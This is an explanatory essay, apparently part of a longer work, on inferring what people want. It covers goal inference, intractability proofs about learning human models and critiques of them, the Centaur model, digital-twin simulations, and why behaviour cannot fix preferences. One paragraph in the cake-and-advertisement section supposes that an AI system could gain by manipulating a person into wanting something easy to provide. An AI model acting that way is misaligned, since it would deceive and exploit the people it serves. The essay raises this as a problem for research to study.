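Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their program, which considers all combinations of beliefs and desires together, could become intractable in more complex settings. They suggest that people might instead alternate between revising their view of someone's desires based on his presumed beliefs and revising their view of his beliefs based on his presumed desires. This needs much less computation but can settle on one explanation and miss others. An observer who starts by assuming that the man with the refilled bottle thinks it contains gin will infer that he wants gin, and one who starts by assuming that he wants gin will infer that he thinks the bottle contains it. In both cases, the observer misses the possibility that he knew about the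 water and wanted it.

### Making the problem smaller

Limiting the number of goals a person pursues at once keeps the number of possible combinations small if the list of possible goals is short. With at most three of 20 goals active, there are 1,351 combinations instead of 1,048,576. With 200 possible goals and the same limit, there are more than 1.3 million, which is why the tractability results also require each goal to have few possible values. Dann, Yao and colleagues report that their software can quickly recognise what other software agents are doing, even when those agents pursue several goals at once. This is encouraging for settings where designers can list the goals in advance, such as a warehouse.

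In ordinary life, the observer has to choose a list of possible goals from everything a person might want, which is a notoriously hard problem. The mother did not consider whether her son wanted to weigh the apple or count the shelves, and inverse planning does not explain how she left these out. Zeppi and Blokpoel consider the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's proposal that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and so easier to interpret. For example, a customer who puts a basket of food on a supermarket counter almost certainly wants to pay for it. Norms of this kind can make behaviour less ambiguous, and habits and rituals may limit how many goals people pursue at once. But Zeppi and Blokpoel find no known social mechanism that keeps the number of values of each goal small, which every known tractable case requires.

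A restricted setting can supply the list of possible goals. For a program that helps people book train tickets, the list can reasonably contain only trips to some place, at some time, for some price. This restriction makes the inference feasible, but it leads to errors whenever someone's goal is not on the list. For example, the program will misinterpret a user who is looking up trains to find out when her sister will arrive.

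Learned shortcuts avoid the search. An experienced shop assistant recognises a customer who is "just looking" without considering a million combinations of goals. However, somebody or something has to find the shortcut. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three theories of how people choose actions with little computation. In one, people use a toolbox of simple rules; in another, the mind consists of specialised modules; and in the third, people strike the best balance between the quality of a decision and the effort of making it. All three rely on evolution to supply these methods, and Rich and colleagues prove that the problem evolution would have to solve is intractable in each case.

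Their result is about choosing actions, but the same question applies to explanations of goal inference that rely on evolved shortcuts. The result shows that an appeal to evolution is incomplete unless it explains which environments made the search for shortcuts easy enough. It does not show that evolution failed to find good ones, because evolution never had to find them for every conceivable environment. The maze experiments illustrate the other weakness of shortcuts. A rule that follows the latest move is nearly always adequate, but it goes wrong when the important evidence came earlier.

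A language model that reads a story and names a character's motive is also using learned shortcuts. It does a limited amount of computation for each word it reads or writes, so if P ≠ NP, it cannot quickly solve every case of the general problem either. A model could score highly on short stories with a few suggested answers either by reasoning about plans or by using something like the latest-move rule. A more informative test would use stories in which these two methods give different answers, add goals and uncertain events step by step, have the model propose the motives itself, and give people the same stories for comparison.

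Asking the person can reduce the computation far more than any of these methods. Each truthful answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of remaining combinations, so 20 answers are enough to pick out one of 1,048,576. An answer can also overcome an information limit. For example, the student who went straight to the Korean truck could say what he thought was behind the building.

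Understanding an answer requires inference too, because the listener has to work out what the speaker means. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011) analyse models of communication and look for features of a situation that make the models tractable, since these could explain why everyday conversation is so fast. Asking "what do you mean?" when an answer is unclear, which linguists call repair, may also help. Van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues (2020), in *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning*, use simulations and a complexity analysis to argue that repair can reduce the reasoning that conversation demands. If the first answer is ambiguous, the listener can ask again instead of working through every possible meaning. This works only if the speaker knows the answer and is willing to give it.

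## Whether a human model can be learned from data

The methods described so far all start from a model of the person. The supervisor who knows his annotator's error rates must have learned them somehow, and nobody has such figures for everything people do. The obvious way to get a human model is to fit one to records of behaviour. In 2024 researchers published a proof that this is intractable, even for a very rough imitation, while others were fitting models that predicted some human choices fairly well. These results are compatible because the proof concerns a much harder problem than learning about people.

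### The AI-by-Learning problem

The proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw error-free samples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program that produces the behaviour must exist.

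Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. The engineer has room for a program of at most K bits. She has to find a program A that, for situations drawn at random, satisfies

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s| / |B| is the score she would get by picking behaviours at random. Her method has to find such a program with probability only δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Van Rooij and colleagues call such quantities non-negligible.

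This is a very low standard. Suppose a message has 1,000 possible replies, and a person might give any of ten of them. A reply chosen at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If situations are 100 bits long (n = 100) and ε is 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time is good enough. If δ is also 1/n², the engineer's method may fail to find such a program 9,999 times out of 10,000. The program also does not have to match how often people give each reply, which an adequate simulation of a person would have to do.

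### Why the problem is intractable

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw samples, each of which pairs a string x of n bits with a single bit y. The solver also receives a number k and a promise that one of these statements is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits computes y from x correctly every time.
- No program of at most k bits gets y right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

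If c is 0.5 and n is 10,000, the second statement allows an advantage over coin-tossing of about 10⁻³⁰. The solver has to work out which statement is true. Although a perfect program is very different from a useless one, the solver has only the samples, and about 2ᵏ programs might explain them. Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that the problem is intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues show how a fast method for AI-by-Learning, if one existed, could be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver treats each x as a situation and each y as the matching behaviour, and sets K equal to k. One of the two possible behaviours is right, so chance level is 1/2. The solver runs the learning method many times, tests each resulting program on fresh samples, and keeps the best one. If that program does clearly better than chance, the solver returns "yes, a perfect program exists". Otherwise it returns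 "no".

For example, suppose the learning method succeeds in 1 per cent of runs, and that a successful run gives a program that is right at least 51 per cent of the time. After 460 runs, the probability of at least one success is 99 per cent. Testing each program on about 230,000 fresh samples is enough to distinguish 51 per cent accuracy from 50 reliably. If no short program beats chance, it is very unlikely that any of the 460 will appear to reach 51 per cent. The procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Hirahara's result rules out a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, under the standard assumption that fast randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems.

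If the solver let the learning method return programs much longer than k bits, one of them might beat chance even when no short program does, and the test would give the wrong answer. This argument therefore doesn't rule out a method that works only when its programs can be that long.

The difficulty also lies in computation, not in a shortage of data. Suppose each situation has one right answer and the program can have at most 1,000 bits. By a standard inequality, about 140,000 samples would be enough to estimate the accuracy of every such program to within 5 percentage points. A computer with unlimited speed could then pick the best of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, but the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the program's length. Van Rooij and colleagues write that realistic situations would require an astronomical amount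 of time and number of samples, but the proof supports only the claim about time.

### Whether the theorem is about people

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have worse data and less freedom than Dr. Ingenia, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data. They infer that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in lenient tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this to single abilities such as language or reasoning, because if engineers could efficiently learn models of the parts and efficiently combine them, they could efficiently learn the whole, which the theorem rules out.

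In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof uses no facts about people. The proof requires a learning method that succeeds on samples from any polynomial-time program, but human behaviour is only one source of samples, or a family of similar ones. A method might learn very well from people and fail on the artificial samples of Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver could not use such a method, so the proof would fail. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern from examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known in broad terms since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some such patterns are unlearnable.

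Guerzhoy argues that something is wrong with the proof by letting the situations be pictures and the behaviours be labels. Every line of the proof stays the same, so it would equally show that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, is intractable. Yet neural networks have learned to do this well since 2012. The proof would even show that it is intractable to learn the trivial task of sorting pictures into those darker and those lighter than a medium grey.

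An NP-hard problem can have easy instances. The puzzle of choosing guests, for example, is easy if each condition mentions at most two guests. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about people therefore has to use the structure of what people do. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences, and the scenes they talk about have the regularities of natural images. Requiring that a fast program can generate the samples doesn't capture this structure, because a fast program can also generate gibberish.

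The theorem looks strong because its standard for success is so low, but that low standard also counts against applying it to people. A program that replied with random strings of letters would almost never sound human, because nearly all such strings are gibberish. A program that always replied "Sorry, could you say that again?" would give a reply that a person might give in most conversations, and so would do far better than chance. AI-by-Learning as defined would therefore be easy if the samples came from real conversation. One could raise the standard by requiring the program to match how often people give each reply, but then a proof of intractability would have to show that people's actual replies are hard to learn.

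Any practical learning method also has an inductive bias, a tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional neural network, which looks for the same local features in every part of a picture and therefore learns from photographs more easily than a method without this bias. Such a bias might make human behaviour learnable even though a blind search would take impractically long. Children are some evidence for this, since they learn to speak and behave like the people around them in a few years, from far fewer samples than exist on the internet. Their brains presumably have a suitable bias, and the theorem gives no reason to think that an engineer couldn't find one, although that may be hard.

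In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) argues that if producing creatures that can talk is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on earth, since a physical process did produce them. This is suggestive, but Dr. Ingenia has to copy an existing species from samples of its behaviour, which evolution did not have to do, and evolution had billions of years.

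Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a later article by van Rooij and Guest, repeats the claim that training AI systems to reach human-level cognition is intractable. Guerzhoy's mathematical objection seems decisive, but he doesn't claim to have shown that such training is tractable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues' point that a guarantee of success would require a method known to work is sound even without the theorem.

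### People who follow algorithms

The proof might still apply to people if human behaviour contained enough of the hard patterns. One reason to think it does is that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If someone asked a patient person to apply a complicated procedure to a thousand numbers, the answers would be as hard to learn as the procedure. Guerzhoy considers this the natural way to repair the proof but finds several difficulties with it.

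Some behaviour of this kind is impossible to learn, however much computing power the learner has, because the data lack the necessary information. A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that two people share and use once. To send "YES" with a pad that begins 3, 20, 8, a man moves each letter forward by the matching number of places in the alphabet, which gives "BYA". If the training data include his messages but not his pad, no learner can predict what he will write. Guerzhoy does not find this information limit interesting, because whoever chose the data left out exactly what a learner would need.

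A learner can have enough data to determine the answer and still need a very long search to find it. Suppose a woman reads rows of 100 random ones and zeros. For each row, she counts the ones in the same secret positions and says whether the count is odd or even. If she never makes a mistake, a little over a hundred rows are enough to find the positions by solving linear equations. If she gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, a few hundred rows are still enough to determine the positions, but solving the equations no longer finds them. There are about 10³⁰ sets of positions to try, and the time the best known methods take grows almost exponentially with the length of the row. Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise. It is closely related to Learning With Errors, a problem on which modern encryption relies.

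But few people can hold a long computation in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps. If the woman writes "odd" or "even" after each digit, anyone who reads her notes can see which digits made her change the word and work out the secret positions after a few rows. Guerzhoy points out that data which include people's working may be much easier to learn from than data which include only their final answers.

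It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice. Most follow ones they were taught, such as long division or the rules for filling in a tax return. If all the algorithms people use, or similar ones, appear as computer code in the training data, a learner could copy them instead of discovering them from examples. People sometimes use encryption and other procedures designed to be hard to reverse, but the code for those is usually public, so the learner would lack only the key.

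To repair the proof, one would therefore have to find a part of human behaviour that can't be learned even from data that include the intermediate steps, and then explain why that part matters. A model that can't predict the output of a person's cipher could still predict nearly everything else about her. That gap is probably tolerable in an AI system meant to help her.

### When hidden states make learning hard

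Much of what drives people is hidden, which could make learning from their behaviour hard even without ciphers. An earlier section covered estimating a hidden state when the model is known. Learning the model itself from the observations is harder, and Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch examined that task in *Learning Nonsingular Phylogenies and Hidden Markov Models* (2006).

The probabilities in a hidden Markov model can be written as two tables, one for changes of state and one for observations, each with a row for every hidden state. Mossel and Roch proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the model if no row in either table is close to a weighted combination of the other rows in that table. They also showed that, without this condition, learning hidden Markov models is at least as hard as learning parity with noise.

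The annotator, who mislabels 5 per cent of pictures when alert and 30 per cent when tired, satisfies the condition. Suppose her supervisor does not know these numbers, or even that she has two states. If she is tired half the time, 17.5 per cent of her labels are wrong. But after a wrong label, the next one is wrong about 25 per cent of the time, because mistakes cluster in her tired spells. The excess over 17.5 per cent shrinks by a fifth with each further label, and the supervisor can use this to work out how long the spells last. With enough labels, he can also recover both error rates, but he can't tell from the labels whether the worse state is tiredness or boredom.

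A hidden Markov model of the woman who counts ones violates the condition. It needs a few hundred states, which record how far along the row of digits she is, what digit she is reading, and whether her count so far is odd or even. Until she answers, the next digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero whether her count is odd or even, so states that differ only in the count have identical rows.

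This hardness result assumes that parity with noise is hard to learn, which nobody has proved. It applies to a class of models and not to any particular person. It would matter for people whose hidden states leave no trace for a long time and then determine something important. A man who silently counts his brother's slights, and stops speaking to him after the tenth, is a little like this. But he probably becomes colder after the sixth, and his tone would then give the learner some evidence of the count.

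A learner can fail on such a model and still have an excellent average score. Each row of the counting example has 101 observations, and the first 100 are unpredictable coin flips. A program that knows nothing about the secret positions predicts those 100 as well as any program could and fails only on the woman's answer. Her answer may be the only observation anyone cares about, but it is less than 1 per cent of the total. Measurements of real human models have the same problem, because a high average can come from the parts of behaviour that are easy to predict.

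### Predicting choices in experiments

The most ambitious human model fitted so far is probably Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They took a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on transcripts of psychology experiments. According to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, the transcripts covered more than 10 million trials by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Given a description of the task and a participant's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

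Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the participant did. A lower score is better, and a model that tosses a coin between two options scores 0.69. For participants whose data they had held back from training, Centaur averaged 0.44. Models that psychologists had designed for the individual tasks averaged 0.56, and the language model without the extra training averaged 0.58. In terms of a typical probability for the choice a person made, these scores correspond to about 64, 57 and 56 per cent. (The typical probability is a geometric mean, so confident mistakes pull it down sharply.)

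One of the tasks, the two-step task, shows what such scores can hide. In a common version, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes flies to the other one. On the planet, she asks one of two aliens for treasure, and each alien's chance of giving it changes slowly. Suppose her spaceship flies to the planet it rarely visits, and she finds treasure there. If she repeats choices that led to treasure, which psychologists call a model-free strategy, she will choose the same spaceship again. If she considers where each spaceship usually flies, which is a model-based strategy, she will choose the other one, because it is more likely to take her back to that planet.

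*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur, uses a learning model fitted to people's choices as the nearest substitute for a human baseline, because this task has no simple percentage of correct answers that could serve as one. The paper reports that Centaur scores 0.51 on the task, which means it typically gave a probability of about 60 per cent to the option the participant chose, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss between two options. Some of the remaining error must come from randomness in the participants, which no model could predict, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

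Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-step task without feeding it a real participant's choices. Across many runs, its behaviour ranged from model-free to model-based with a cluster at each end, as people's does. This shows that Centaur can reproduce the mix of strategies in a group, but not that it can tell which strategy a particular person will use before they have made any choices.

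Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a task with a new cover story, a task with a changed structure, and a task from a domain missing from its training data. In each case it predicted people's behaviour better than the language model without the extra training. These tasks do test generalisation, but all of them are psychology experiments in which a person reads instructions and picks from a short list of options. They leave out the kind of flexibility that van Rooij and colleagues describe, where a person can play chess, work out why her opponent has angrily left the room, and later use the scene in a novel.

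Critics disagree with Binz and colleagues mainly about what good prediction shows. Pirolli describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition" and notes that Binz and colleagues toned down an earlier claim to have built the first unified model of human cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with sorting. Many different procedures put a list in order, and brains, computers or water pipes could carry out each of them, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which procedure produced it. Someone who only wants to forecast the next choice can ignore this. It matters more when conditions change, because procedures that agree on all the data so far may differ in a new case, and it matters even more for inferring what people want.

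### Simulating particular people

Other researchers have tried to simulate individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. This project set the pattern for later ones. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Olivier Toubia and colleagues used written surveys instead, asking 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and building a "digital twin" of each person from the answers. Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) then tested such twins in 19 further studies, which included materials new to both the people and the twins.

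| Study | What the model predicted | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | A person's answers to a standard social survey | 69 per cent correct | The same people repeated 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later |
| Toubia and colleagues | A person's answers to questions held back from the twin | 72 per cent accuracy | The same people scored 82 per cent when they answered again |
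| Peng and colleagues | A person's responses in 19 new studies | 75 per cent accuracy, correlation of about 0.2 | Models that knew only the person's demographics were just as accurate |

Park and colleagues divided 69 by 81 and reported that their simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interviews added 14 percentage points. The simulations did worse on economic games, in which people decide how to share or invest money, than on the survey.

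Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, because a model can't be expected to predict random changes of mind. But it makes the simulations look closer to perfect than they are. Suppose a man answers yes with probability 0.9 each time he is asked a question. Two of his answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, while a model that always predicts yes is right 90 per cent of the time. The best possible model can therefore score above 100 per cent on this scale.

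Simulations can reproduce group results even when they predict individuals poorly. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their participants and on the simulations. The participants reproduced four of the five original findings, and the simulations reproduced the same four. Errors about individuals partly cancel in an average, as long as they don't all lean the same way. Simulations could therefore help a researcher find out which of two messages persuades more people.

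The 19 new studies show why accuracy and correlation can give such different impressions. Suppose people rate a product from 1 to 5, half of them answer 3 and half answer 5, and a model predicts 4 for everybody. If accuracy is scored by closeness, each prediction is off by one point on a scale that spans four, so the model is 75 per cent accurate even though its predictions don't distinguish between the two groups. Correlation measures whether the model gives higher predictions for the people who give higher answers. With bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.2 means that the model would pick the higher scorer of two random people only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

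Detailed personal information improved the correlation in these studies but not the accuracy. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's. The twins worked better on social and personality questions than on political ones, and better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. Averaging doesn't cancel this kind of error. If a company used twins to test how the public would react to a new policy, its predictions might be worst for the people with the most unusual reasons to object.

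None of these failures is evidence for the theorem, because the models all had limited data about each person and a better method might have learned much more. The successes don't refute the theorem either, since a method can predict survey answers without being able to learn every pattern that a fast program could generate. The studies suggest a way to test whether more data would close the gap. Researchers could give a model progressively longer records of the same people, ask about situations unlike any in the records, and measure how well its predictions correlate with the actual differences between people. If the correlation kept rising, the shortfall would have been mostly a lack of information. If it levelled off well below the limit set by how consistently people repeat their own answers, the cause could be a poor learning method or facts about a person that no questionnaire or interview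 reveals.

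## Why behaviour does not determine preferences

Suppose researchers with unlimited data and computing power built a program that predicted exactly what one woman would do in any situation. An AI system meant to help her would still need to know which of her actions were mistakes. If she took the motorway to work every morning and sat in traffic, the program would correctly predict that she would do it again tomorrow. The prediction would not show whether she liked the motorway or had never noticed the quicker road through the village.

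Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computation and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. It is much easier than the real problem, where data and computation are both limited, but Christiano considers it wide open.

An AI system that copied the table would do only as well as the woman. To do better, it must sometimes depart from the table, and it needs a model of her errors to determine where. Christiano therefore sees the error model as the main part of the problem. Every error model that reproduces the table predicts equally well, so predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models, cannot distinguish them.

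A crude error model is often good enough for narrow tasks. A driver going from one town to another mostly wants to arrive safely, and an observer can treat the wobbles in her steering as noise. Christiano doubts this would work for someone designing a city or running a company. He also thinks cognitive science may one day conclude that the question of what a person really wants was never well defined.

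### Three accounts of a man who eats cake

A canteen offers a man cake or salad every day, and he always takes cake. Several explanations fit his behaviour, as with the woman who always uses the stairs.

| Account | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | He takes what he wants most |
| Perfectly irrational salad-lover | Salad | He takes what he wants least |
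| Creature of habit | Neither | He takes cake whatever he wants |

If a man buys cake because he likes it, a friend buying him lunch should get him cake. If he buys it because he likes salad and does the opposite of what he enjoys, the friend should get him salad. If he has no preference, either will do. Watching him respond to a price rise doesn't rule out the second explanation. If he stops buying cake when it reaches £10, he could still be a salad lover who does the opposite of what he enjoys, as long as he also enjoys losing money.

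Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

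They also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show how much harm this ignorance could do. Suppose an AI system orders the man's lunch, and each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to him. He loses the most, 2, if he gets a dish worth −1 when he could have had one worth 1. If the system always orders cake, he may lose 2. The most cautious choice is to toss a coin, but his expected loss could still be 1. In general, whatever the system does, some reward function makes the expected loss at least half the largest possible loss.

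The ambiguity extends to manipulation. Suppose an advertisement makes a man buy something he had never wanted. He may now want it and be acting rationally, or the advertisement may have overridden his judgement. Both explanations fit everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI system might gain by manipulating him even if it assigned the first explanation a low probability, because it could make him want something that was very easy to provide.

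### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its description length (Kolmogorov complexity), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the theory. A common prior based on this measure halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

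Their argument starts with the shortest program for any planner and reward function that fit the policy. Running that planner on that reward function produces the policy, and a few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of these degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else;
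- the previous pair with both parts reversed, so that the planner takes the action with the lowest reward and the person gets −1 for doing what the policy prescribes.

If the shortest program is a million bits long and the extra lines add 300, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,300 bits. On the second account, the woman on the motorway wants to do exactly what she does, including sitting in the traffic jam.

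Any sensible account of a person's behaviour can be reversed in the same way. If a planner and a reward function fit the person's policy, then so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward function, and describing them takes only a few more bits. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the person loves something or hates it.

These results depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the correct account of a person, making that account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can perform operations such as reversing a sign, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also consider measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs, and show that similar degenerate pairs still score well on them.

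A more serious limitation is that a pair can be nearly the simplest and still be far less probable than the simplest. Under the halving prior, a pair 300 bits longer than another is 2³⁰⁰ times less probable. If the sensible account of a person were the simplest, this prior would strongly favour it over the first two degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore requires the sensible account to be considerably longer, which they conjecture but do not prove.

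They give several reasons for the conjecture. A sensible account has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as rational where people disagree. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

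None of this shows that the sensible account is longer. An account can contain more information than the behaviour and still be the shortest way to produce it. For example, "a bus every 12 minutes from six o'clock" is shorter than a list of the day's buses, and you can also use it to work out when the next bus would have come if the service had run later. The argument also seems to apply to physics, where a "law" that lists every event fits all the data, yet few people conclude that physicists should ignore simplicity. The analogy is imperfect, because there is good evidence that the universe follows simple laws and much weaker evidence that wants and the methods of pursuing them are separate in the brain.

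We therefore don't know whether the sensible account is the simplest. The argument about reversed accounts is much stronger, because it applies even if a brain stores wants separately. An observer can rule out a complete reversal by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. But this assumption doesn't come from the data, and it still allows the account in which people want to do exactly what they do.

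### Whether a complete brain scan would help

An observer who could see how someone makes a decision would know more than one who knew only their policy. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can win only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting as if he has them. Alice calls. Calling makes sense if she wants his money and judges his hand by the odds. It also makes sense if she is in love with him, wants him to win, and judges his hand by his confidence.

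If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell from the code whether she estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was high, or estimated it from Bob's manner and called when it was low, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" meant what its name suggests. A brain has no such labels. Suppose a scan of the cake-eater finds neurons that fire more for cake than for salad, and a circuit that makes him reach for whatever excites them most. The wiring would be the same whether those neurons represented liking, which would make him a rational cake-lover, or disgust, which would mean he always takes what disgusts him.

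Armstrong concludes that preferences are an interpretation of a person rather than a further fact about their brain. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts this kind of interpretation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one attributes beliefs and desires to something to predict it. One can test such an attribution by checking the predictions. But this test is not enough when the purpose is to decide which preferences to satisfy, because two interpretations can lead to the same predictions but opposite actions.

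The scan would still narrow the possible interpretations. Suppose the same neurons fire when the man drinks water after a hot walk and stop firing when he burns his hand. If they represented disgust, water would disgust him when he was thirsty and burns would not. An observer who assumes only that burns are bad for him can rule out disgust and conclude that he likes cake. With brain data, an observer can infer much more from a few assumptions, but still needs those assumptions.

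Presumably the man knows he likes cake, and this knowledge is somewhere in his brain. But saying "I like cake" is more behaviour, and the perfectly irrational salad-lover would say it too. His statement is evidence only if people usually know what they want and say so. This is a reasonable assumption, but people's reports of their values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions, so the system also has to decide which reports to believe.

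*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the difficulty of identifying rewards among the problems with learning from demonstrations, and presents human feedback as an alternative. But a system also needs a model of the human to interpret feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be influenced to express their preferences in a way that fits the model more closely.

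### Shared assumptions and an alien observer

People interpret one another's behaviour and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. *Figuring out what Alice wants* calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" for this reason. If designers could extract the assumptions people already use, an AI system wouldn't need to derive them from philosophy.

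Armstrong and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah have argued about how well an observer without these assumptions would do. Shah suggested that a well-meaning human could help an alien. The human would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones if she was very cautious until she had learned how the alien's mind worked. Shah would be surprised if a very intelligent person couldn't learn this.

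Armstrong replied with a story about an alien who studies humans. Members of her species are sincere when they speak in public with strong emotion, so she assumes that people are too. She finds plenty of support for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but their obedience fits the praise better than the mockery. When someone quietly takes her aside to explain her mistake, she ignores the explanation because the conversation is private and calm. People then try an emotional speech in public, but it seems so unnatural that she ignores that too.

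The story illustrates how a wrong assumption can make an observer reject the evidence against it. It doesn't show that an alien mind is unlearnable, and Armstrong says he is unsure whether it is. The alien fails partly because she is overconfident. She could have considered both possibilities and checked what people said in public and in private against facts they had a reason to lie about. That would show her when people are honest about facts, but she would still have to assume that they are honest about their wants in the same settings. Shah's advice to be cautious is sensible whether or not the alien ever learns what people want.

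### What behaviour can settle

Suppose that normative assumptions settle the planner completely, so an observer knows that a person is Boltzmann-rational and knows the value of β. Several reward functions may still fit the behaviour, in which case the reward function is only partially identifiable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculate how much remains uncertain and when it matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, with unlimited samples, and let g(R) be what one wants to compute from it. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions R and R′,

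f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′).

For example, a Boltzmann-rational man behaves the same whether he values cake at 2 and salad at 1, or cake at 12 and salad at 11. A restaurant that wants to serve his favourite doesn't need to know which values are right, because he prefers cake either way.

Rewards that cancel over time also leave such a person's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. A woman gets an extra 9 for entering the kitchen, loses 1 for each step she stays there, and loses 10 when she leaves. However long she stays, the discounted amounts add up to zero, so they don't affect where she goes.

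Behaviour also does not reveal how much reward a person gets from each possible result of an action. Suppose a man's bus is crowded half the time, and his choices show that a ride is worth 6 to him on average. He may value every ride at 6, or an empty bus at 10 and a crowded one at 2, or the other way round. A system that plans his trips on this route can ignore the difference. But if he moves to a city where nine buses in ten are crowded, the average ride is worth 6, 2.8 or 9.2 to him, depending on which is true.

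Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits all the old data can give the action any average reward in the new one. This assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the man's choices showed that rides were worth 6 on average in the first city and 2.8 in the second, only rewards of 10 for an empty bus and 2 for a crowded one would fit. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that their problem is different, because watching the salad-lover in more environments doesn't reveal that he is irrational.

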